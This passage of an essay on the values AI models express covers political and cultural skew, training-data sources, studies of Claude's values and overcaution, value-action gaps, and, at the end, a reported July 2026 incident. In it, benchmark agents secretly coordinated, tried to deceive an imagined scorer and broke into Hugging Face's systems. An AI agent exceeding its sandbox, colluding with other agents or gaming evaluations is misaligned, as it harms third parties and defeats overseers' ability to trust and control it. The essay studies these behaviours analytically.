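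score = Σ wᵢ · (Uᵢ − average Uᵢ), summed over the 150 policies

The method chooses the weights wᵢ so that the scores differ as much as possible. The first score accounted for 74.0% of the variation between the lists, and the second for 8.8%. The first score separated left from right, although the method used no information about parties, and most of the language models were close together on the left.

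The 74% is less informative than it seems because one language model, Llama, simulated the politicians and may have made them more predictably partisan than the real people are. A senator who breaks with the party on farming or trade would lower the figure, but a simulation that exaggerates the senator's party loyalty would miss this. The clustering of the models is more trustworthy because their utilities came from their own answers, but the measured distance between that cluster and any real politician depends on how accurately Llama simulated the politician.

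Few users ask a model to choose between policies or agree with numbered statements, and they are more likely to ask for help with an essay or a speech. In 2025, Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench to measure political slant in this kind of writing. It combines 212 political issues with about 3,900 templates based on real requests for writing help. The leading models they tested had similar slants, and all were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on the issues where the researchers could compare the text with American voters' opinions. The left lean is therefore not just a product of questionnaires. A slanted draft is also more likely to matter than a questionnaire answer, since the user may publish it.

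### The politics of the training data

Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models to see whether it could explain this lean. They chose models whose pretraining datasets did not overlap, and they also had the post-training data for one of them, Olmo 3. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

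| Training data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

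The true skew may be larger, because the sorting models missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. In a set of news articles labelled by people, they identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Perhaps models that lean left tend to classify left-leaning text as neutral. A separate count of articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets showed the same skew in three of the pretraining collections.

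Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. For each issue, they gave the documents a stance score,

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so that 75 documents in favour and 25 against would score 0.5. They measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each statement had 72 versions, and the model answered each version 30 times. The correlation between data and model across the eight issues averaged 0.88. It was already 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3 and its main pretraining collection, and 0.96 for the model after supervised fine-tuning and the data used for that stage.

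The collections resembled each other too closely to show that each model had absorbed the politics of its own training data. Their average correlation with one another was 0.96, so a model's opinions would probably have matched data it had never seen almost as well. Pythia's results also don't fit that explanation well. Pythia was trained on the pretraining collection with the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text, yet it was the only model with a slight preference for restricting migration, and its correlation with its data (0.66) could be due to chance. However, Pythia gave many invalid answers, so its opinions are hard to measure. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish cause.

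The study still makes it harder to attribute the left lean to post-training alone, because the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same directions as the finished model, though less strongly. But the post-training data was far more one-sided, and supervised fine-tuning tends to exaggerate the majority opinion in its examples. The most likely explanation for Olmo 3 is that pretraining produced a mild lean and post-training strengthened it.

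The four pretraining collections came from three developers with different standards, yet all favoured the same side on every issue. This suggests that ordinary filtering does little to change the direction of the skew. Filtering mainly changed how strongly the collections favoured that side, for instance on economic policy.

### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues provide better evidence of cause, because they changed a model's training text and measured the effect. They studied news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected, collecting 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology.

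They first searched for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the official articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

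The companies behind the main commercial models do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested the models for memorized text. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the official articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web, so the official text was probably in their training data.

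The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave every version standard post-training in English. The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and checked whether each answer was more favourable to the government than that of a model without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, this would happen about half the time.

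After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that it was a democracy instead, while the version trained on general web text said that it was an autocratic state. The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful part of the design because it shows that the script had an effect beyond that of Chinese news about the same events. The effect also persisted after the English post-training.

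The experiment may exaggerate what happens in a commercial model, which is trained on official articles mixed with a vast amount of other text. In the experiment, the official articles came at the end of pretraining, when new text may have an unusually large influence. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs had most of their effect even when added in the last 1% of base training.

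The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to the Chinese version of a question and one to the English version. Both answers were shown in the same language and without labels. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. The pattern was stronger in larger models. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions.

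Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and patriotic writing by ordinary people could explain some of it. Together with the experiment, though, it is strong evidence that governments already influence models they do not control.

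Even a model that reflects its training text faithfully may not reflect what the writers valued. Arguments for alignment by default assume that people write about what they care about, but a journalist who publishes a government script may not believe it. Predicting that script teaches a model what the government wanted people to read, and copies of it across the web make the views in it look more common than they are.

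### Factual accuracy and deliberate choices

Some apparent political bias may just be accuracy. If supporters of one party are more likely to accept a well-established finding about the climate, a model that states the finding correctly will look closer to that party. Training it to give answers halfway between the parties' views would make it less accurate. Facts also matter to policy choices, so a model that takes the evidence on pollution into account might reasonably favour stricter rules.

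Factual accuracy can't explain most of the skews. No fact determines how proud people should be of their country or how important God should be in their lives. Many policy questions also depend on how much weight to give to liberty, equality or tradition. Accuracy explains the results on China especially poorly, because how democratic the Chinese government is doesn't depend on the language of the question. A fair test would separate factual questions from value questions and check whether the political lean disappears from the value questions. Ceron and colleagues recommend more research on how models' political stances relate to factual accuracy.

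Deliberate choices by developers explain some skews directly. In two well-known cases that Waight and colleagues mention, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its assistant Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, and Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Chinese law requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes the resulting omissions from biases that models inherit from society. A Chinese assistant that won't discuss a protest may still have been trained on many texts about it.

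Developers' choices about training text and about how a model should behave often push its values in the same direction. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region influences the training data, supported languages and moderation policies, and that outsiders can't easily separate these effects. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may influence it more than it would a model that supports many languages. Russian law and local norms may also influence it.

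### How much of the skew comes from pretraining

The evidence that a skew comes from pretraining is strongest for the influence of state media. Researchers added state media text to the pretraining of small open models, kept the later training the same and saw the answers change. For commercial models, the evidence consists of memorised phrases and differences between languages, which are consistent with the same explanation but do not prove it.

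The left lean in politics has a more mixed origin. The Olmo 3 base model leaned left before post-training, and so did its pretraining data. But Olmo 3 is only one family of models, and its post-training data leaned much further left. The clustering of finished assistants on American policy doesn't settle where the lean comes from. As with their utilities in general, similar post-training could explain the clustering as well as overlapping pretraining data could.

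The cultural skew is the best documented of the three but the least well explained. Tao and colleagues attributed it to the composition of the training data, which is plausible given how much of the web is in English. But they, Nguyen and Ahmad, and Daryani and colleagues all tested models without varying the training text. Post-training could also produce the skew, through raters who prefer tolerant, individualistic answers or example conversations written mainly in English. The large improvement when a prompt names a country suggests that pretraining gives models knowledge of many cultures, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training makes the Western one the default.

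## Values that models express in real conversations

An assistant also expresses values when it improves a cover letter or helps someone decide whether to leave a job, because its answer favours some considerations over others. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in hundreds of thousands of such answers from Claude. They all worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

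### Finding values in conversations

The researchers began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025. Of these, 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest were with other Claude 3 and 3.5 models. All the models had already gone through extensive post-training, so the study can't show what pretraining contributed to their values.

To remove conversations that were mainly about facts, the researchers had a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate how subjective each conversation was on a four-point scale. A question about the chemical formula for photosynthesis belongs at the bottom, and one about whether the user would be happier on a rural homestead or in a city tech job belongs at the top. The researchers kept the upper two levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%. These included technical advice as well as personal dilemmas, because a question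 about how best to scale a database counted as mostly subjective.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values in the assistant's answers, in one to four words each. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, so they measured what Claude expresses. For example, if a user complains of being in the wrong role at work and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The model listed users' values only when users stated them explicitly. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations, and the system discarded any label that came from only one or a few conversations.

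The researchers published the labels for two conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In one, a user wanted proof that Islamic law forbids currency trading. The assistant described the disagreement among scholars and suggested consulting one, even when the user insisted. The labels were epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. In the other, a user wanted shorter product titles for artificial food decorations, and the assistant wrote them. The labels were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. These show little more than that the assistant did what the user asked, whereas the labels for the first conversation describe a choice that another assistant might have made differently.

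Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the model's labels for the assistant's values 98.8% of the time and its labels for users' values 93.8% of the time. This test is fairly lenient because reviewers judged whether the labels covered the values they would have thought of themselves, which is an easier standard than matching labels written independently. The researchers also didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

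The process produced 3,307 different values. Software grouped labels with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then 26, then five broad domains. A Claude model named the groups, and the researchers corrected the names by hand.

| Domain | Typical concerns | Share of all value expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Efficiency, quality, use of resources | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Accuracy, logic, learning | 22.2% |
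| Social | Respect, community, relationships | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, ethics, preventing harm | 13.9% |
| Personal | Authenticity, autonomy, growth | 11.1% |

### Humanlike values or a job description

The system found an average of four values per conversation with Claude, and it found no values in only 1.4% of conversations. The five most common values made up nearly 24% of the total. The table combines Claude's ten most common values with the ten that users stated most often.

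| Value | Conversations where Claude expressed it | Conversations where users stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Not in top ten |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Not in top ten |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | Not in top ten |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | Not in top ten |
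| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Directness | Not in top ten | 1.5% |
| Clear communication | Not in top ten | 1.4% |
| Simplicity | Not in top ten | 1.3% |
| Precision | Not in top ten | 1.0% |

The percentages for Claude are higher partly because the system counted values that Claude only implied. The two lists are quite similar, with six values in common, but the users' list is a poor guide to what people care about most. In 2001, the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared surveys from many countries and found that people usually ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism highest. Someone who wants a clearer email has no reason to mention any of these. Authenticity, the users' top value, is also less personal than it sounds, because users expressed it most often when they wanted help with marketing content, fiction or job applications.

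Schwartz defines values as holding across situations. Huang and colleagues point out that Claude's most common values fit this definition, since transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least from task to task. They suggest that these values may guide Claude in a way that could be similar to how values guide people. However, Claude was working as an assistant in all of these tasks, so the study did not test whether it would express the same values outside that role.

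Service norms are humanlike in the sense that people in many jobs hold them, and a model could have learned them from the writing of conscientious professionals. But Anthropic also trained these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a later statement of its aims, still calls for Claude to be "exceptionally helpful". Helpfulness topping the list is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but hardly any evidence about what human text would have produced without it. Service norms also don't determine whom a system should serve, since an accountant can be helpful, thorough and highly professional while working for an embezzler.

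Comparing models with people is fairer when both write about the same thing. In *Whose Values?* (2025), Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha came close to this by having language models rewrite constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic discussions. Human annotators found more benevolence and universalism in the rewritten comments, and less of the conservative values. The models moved the text towards values that people everywhere tend to rank highly, but also away from some that many people hold, much as the models' survey answers would suggest.

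### How the task changes the values

Huang and colleagues also looked for values that were unusually common in particular kinds of conversation. For each pair of a value and a task, they calculated

r = (O − E) / √[E(1 − p)(1 − q)]

where O is how often the two occurred together, E is how often they would do so if they were unrelated, and p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. They counted a result as significant if r was above 4.33, a strict threshold that allows for the thousands of values they tested.

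Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" when giving relationship advice, and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology. The statistic r was 24.55 for "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial historical events. That is overwhelming evidence of a connection between the value and the topic, but the connection may not be strong, because r also grows with sample size. Doubling every count would multiply r by about 1.4 even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same.

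Because values depend on the task, their overall frequencies depend on what people happen to want:

overall share of a value = Σ (share of conversations on task t) × (share of those that express the value), summed over tasks

How often Claude resists its users also depends on what they use it for. It strongly resisted them in 9.4% of creative writing conversations but 0.7% of those about software. The same model would have an overall rate of about 5% if conversations were split equally between these two tasks, and about 1.6% if 90% of them were about software.

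The mix of tasks affects the study's comparison between models. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of subjective conversations, against 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This doesn't show that Opus had firmer principles, because people used it unusually often for academic papers and fiction. In creative writing, it strongly resisted 7.9% of the time, less than the main sample (9.4%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.5%), and it never did so in software conversations. Huang and colleagues write that Opus remained more "values-laden" after they controlled for the task. Its strong support for users' values in creative writing (58.7% against 40.2% in the main sample) fits that claim, but its resistance does not.

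Studying a single service avoids much of this problem because the assistant's task stays the same. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) examined 16,908 sessions with a career counsellor based on ChatGPT to identify the values central to each conversation and where the assistant's conduct conflicted with them. The results may not extend to other tasks.

### Agreeing with the user

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify how the assistant responded to the user's values. They report the results as percentages of the conversations in which the user expressed or implied a value, but the figures add up to only 64.3%, the share of all subjective conversations in which that happened. The last column corrects for this.

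| Claude's response to the user's values | All subjective conversations | Conversations where the user had a value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude therefore supported users' values about two-thirds of the time, not the "nearly 45%" the study reports. The classification of Claude's responses is less reliable than the value labels. Reviewers agreed with it 90% of the time and found it hard to tell mild support from strong, because an assistant sounds enthusiastic about most things. The classifier also tended to label responses as strong support when Claude was only writing persuasive text at a user's request.

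The researchers say Claude mirrors a user when it expresses the same value the user did. They measured mirroring in a second sample of 641,900 subjective conversations. Among conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude mirrored it in 20.1% of those where it supported the user, 15.3% where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted. Some values were mirrored much more often than others. When a user expressed self-compassion, Claude did too 68.2% of the time. The main sample's figures imply that Claude expressed authenticity in about 43% of conversations where the user did, compared with under 5% of the rest.

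It is hard to know how much of this mirroring is agreement. The instructions for labelling the assistant's values told the model to look for places where the assistant "endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them". If someone asks for an authentic-sounding advertisement and Claude writes one, both sides may get the label "authenticity", even though Claude only did what the user asked. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses nearly the same instruction, so its labels have the same ambiguity. But the method also misses mirroring whenever the two labels differ slightly, such as "clarity" and "clear communication".

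Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a short summary of the study, says that mirroring can be appropriate or "pure sycophancy", and that the results don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to users because an assistant that repeats their values back to them may create an echo chamber, as *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) warns. That paper also cites evidence that models can infer a user's personality from only 15 turns of conversation. Users in the WildChat logs average 2.5 turns, so studies of ordinary logs may underestimate how much a model adapts to someone it talks with for longer.

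Mirroring is also weaker evidence of the model's own values. On the simulator view, the user's words help determine which character the model produces, and a sympathetic listener will naturally pick up the other person's concerns. Values that Claude introduces against the direction of the conversation are better evidence of stable values.

### When Claude resists, and when it should have

Claude most often reframed users' values in conversations about mental health and relationships. A user might stress self-improvement or physical attractiveness, and Claude would respond with emotional validation. Claude most often resisted strongly when users wanted harmful, explicit or unethical content. These users disproportionately expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", and Claude responded with "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention". Claude was more likely to state its own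 values when it resisted or reframed users' values than in routine work, where it usually left them implicit.

Anthropic suggests that Claude's resistance to some requests might reveal its "deepest, most immovable values", as a difficult situation can reveal a person's. But many of these requests probably broke Anthropic's usage policy, and refusing such requests is among the behaviors that developers train most directly. A firm refusal to explain hacking techniques could come from a deep value or from many training examples about hacking. Reframing is somewhat more informative, because no policy requires Claude to comfort someone who wants to be more attractive. But post-training may have selected the persona of a kind adviser here too, and the study didn't compare Claude with a base model.

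The system also found some values that Anthropic had tried to train out, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Each appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations, and most in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations in this sample. Anthropic thinks these values most likely came from jailbreaks, where users trick a model into ignoring its training. The researchers passed possible cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

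Fiction is another possible source. The researchers admit that their method sometimes confuses the values in a text with those of the assistant that wrote it, as when it labels a prayer written by Claude "religious devotion". A story about a tyrant could produce "dominance" in the same way. These low rates are mildly reassuring, but not a reliable estimate of how often Claude behaves badly. The system discarded the rarest labels to protect privacy, and the researchers used a Claude model to identify values. They acknowledge that this model may be biased towards finding helpfulness, which its own training emphasises. For the same reason, it could miss faults that it shares with the assistant.

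### Newer models and other languages

In July 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, on three newer models. The researchers sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally across Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and across the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. They merged the 3,307 values from the first study into 339 and had a Claude model mark whether each was present in a conversation. They then looked for groups of values that tend to occur together, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values. This adjustment is a clear improvement on the first study, in which differences between models could have reflected what people used them for.

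Four axes summarised the patterns: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference and warmth, and often affirmed users' ideas. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth, and more often gave unprompted warnings about risks. The difference was small. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If conversations follow a bell curve along this axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time.

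The values Claude expressed also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is. Uneven pretraining data could explain this, as could post-training that works better in languages with more examples. Anthropic doesn't know which is responsible, or how much of the variation users would want. Speakers of different languages may also phrase their requests in different ways that the adjustments miss. Researchers could rule this out by giving the models identical requests in all 20 languages and comparing the answers.

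According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models under study. Anthropic checked it for language bias using 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. The four axes account for only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments.

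### Comparing companies

Real conversations are a slow way to learn which values a model prioritizes, because most requests don't force it to choose between them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) estimated how often requests do, using the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o-mini picked out the requests for advice, a fairly small share of the total, and rated how central each of Schwartz's 19 basic values was to them. In about a quarter of these requests, at least two central values came from different branches of Schwartz's theory, such as wanting adventure and wanting security.

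Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) created such conflicts on purpose in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values and had three models write requests that would force an assistant to trade one value against the other. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. They gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

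For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and a model matched each answer to a point on the scale. The disagreement over a scenario is

D = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models. The researchers treated 1.5 as high. Six models scoring 6 and six scoring 3 would give exactly that.

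At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. One scenario asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairness, and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Across the most divisive scenarios, Claude models favoured ethical responsibility more than the others, OpenAI's favoured efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured emotional depth. Grok 4's position is unclear because the paper groups it with OpenAI's models on efficiency, while a blog post about the work by Zhang and colleagues groups it with Gemini on emotional depth. Claude models also refused up to seven times as often as others.

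These results describe artificial dilemmas, and the company profiles come only from the dilemmas that divided the models most. The values all came from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did most of the judging, which may have favoured distinctions that are prominent in Claude's own values. Although the requests were designed to cause conflict, more than three-quarters of the scenarios didn't produce a broad split, which fits the earlier evidence that capable models agree about much of what is good and bad.

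The disagreements are more informative about alignment by default. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave, and Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against it. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed most. They found that many such failures involved principles that contradicted each other or were open to interpretation. If pretraining on human text supplied a common set of priorities, models from different companies should give similar answers where the developer's guidance is unclear. In many of these scenarios they didn't. But the companies' training examples and raters also differ, and could have hidden a common default. Zhang and colleagues accept that pretraining data may also have contributed to the differences.

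## Whether expressed values govern what models do

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities fitted to a model's forced choices predicted its decisions when it could answer freely. One question asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. Separately, the researchers used forced choices to estimate the model's utility for saving each painting. The share of questions on which the model named its highest-utility option rose with general ability and passed 60% for the largest models.

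That is probably far better than chance, since a model naming one of ten paintings at random would score about 10%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But a model that had read much more about one painting than the others would probably favour it in both tests, even if nothing like a utility guided either answer. A better test would change the internal activity that tracks utility and check whether the free answers changed too, as researchers did with moral directions and questionnaire ratings.

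### Whether an answer is an action

nostalgebraist, who re-ran the study's exchange-rate experiments, objected that the study only showed which actions models say they would take. Mazeika replied that the painting test used free responses, and that what a language model says is effectively what it does.

nostalgebraist answered that no painting was going to burn, and that the model could surely tell. People facing a real fire don't talk like people answering a psychologist's questionnaire. Real work also looks different to a model, because the text it receives is longer, messier and full of detail about the situation. Mazeika thought few people would agree that an AI must believe a scenario is real before researchers can study its decisions, and called the experiment a valid initial analysis.

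Mazeika is right that text can be an action. A coding agent acts by writing commands, and if it falsely tells a programmer that all tests passed, that statement is itself misconduct. But this doesn't answer nostalgebraist's main objection to the painting test, which was about the situation the model is in. A model may have learned to answer hypothetical questions one way and work on tasks another way, and a test that contains only hypothetical questions can't detect the difference.

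### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values models express with the actions they choose in described situations. It combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as work and religion, and 56 values from Schwartz's theory into 7,392 cases. For each case, a model rated how far it agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged over eight versions of each prompt.

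Their main measure, the alignment rate, is an F1 score. Here it equals

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

where B is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and M is the number in which its two answers disagreed. Cases in which the model endorsed the value both times don't count at all, although they were the majority.

| Model | Alignment rate | Mismatched cases | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose for it |
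|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15.5% | 415 | 729 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14.2% | 626 | 427 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 |

The seven models tested gave matching answers in 81–86% of cases, so the gap between stated values and actions is smaller than it looks from the alignment rates. But this figure overstates the models' consistency, because they endorse most values and many answers would match by chance. A model that endorsed 80% of values at random in each task would match itself 68% of the time. The models did better than that, but not by a wide margin. GPT-3.5 scored low because, when it rejected a value, it still chose the action expressing that value about nine times in ten.

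Some of the mismatches also come more from the test than from the models. In one, a model disagreed with "social power" at work in India but chose an action in which a manager makes decisions, delegates tasks and keeps the team to its deadlines. Most people who dislike domination would still accept that as ordinary management. Shen and colleagues had people from the relevant cultures check 90 of the generated actions and explanations, and the reviewers judged 88% of the actions correct. If about 12% of all the actions were faulty, those errors could explain a good part of a 14–19% mismatch.

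*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the study's 3,000 dilemmas for an AI system and labelled the values behind each option, using 16 categories. In one dilemma, an AI that is developing treatments for incurable diseases has been faking some of its test results, but shutting it down would stop trials that are helping dying patients. The model must decide whether to hide the deception in its report. Telling the truth counts as a win for truthfulness over protection.

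The researchers turned these wins into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In its standard form, the probability that value a beats value b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

so a value rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, in 1,200 questions covering every pair.

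The correlation between the stated and chosen rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, chance could easily produce either figure, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked and first when choosing. The choices were not random, since Claude's chosen ranking was more consistent across five settings, such as healthcare and education (0.762, where 1 is perfect agreement), than its stated ranking was across five wordings of the question (0.550). Chiu and colleagues also report that values inferred from choices predicted risky behaviour on a separate benchmark.

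It is less clear that these models were choosing by the values on the labels. If a model followed a rule against deceiving its overseers, every value that Claude 3.5 Sonnet attached to the honest option would gain points, even if that value played no part in the decision. Privacy may have come first partly because safety training also favours the options that respected it. And a question about privacy and truthfulness in the abstract doesn't specify whose privacy is at stake or what the consequences of telling the truth would be.

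Both studies still support the modest conclusion that a model's account of its values is a poor guide even to its choices in written scenarios. *Knowing But Not Doing* found that the same is true of people to some extent.

### Moral biases stronger than people's

Something irrelevant can also govern a model's decision instead of its values. In 2025, Cheung and colleagues reported in the journal PNAS that language models showed some moral biases more strongly than people did. They gave several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best result, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good.

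A second experiment found a bias that people did not share. Most of the models tended to answer "no", however the researchers worded the question. For example, if an employee discovered a colleague's fraud, a model with this bias would answer "no" whether the employee asked "Should I report it?" or "Should I keep quiet?" No view about loyalty or honesty could produce both answers. Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

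Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning. This is plausible, since developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and a model could easily generalise from refusing requests to recommending inaction. But base models answer erratically, which may make the effect of fine-tuning look larger than it is, as in the political tests. Itzhak and colleagues, by contrast, traced cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. Omission bias is common in people, so pretraining may supply a mild version that fine-tuning strengthens, as seems to have happened with Olmo 3's political lean.

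### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

These experiments all used written dilemmas. In July 2026, AI agents faced a moral choice with real consequences, and several hundred chose badly.

OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit weaknesses in software. The instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

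METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the most detailed account of their motives in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

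Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that the specified weakness is no use against 30–40% of the target programs. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without using that weakness, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They put much of their collective effort into deceiving this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for information about it. But OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

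METR used AI to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
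| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these reasons are about passing the test, and none suggests a wish to harm Hugging Face. But the investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its analysis may be too charitable.

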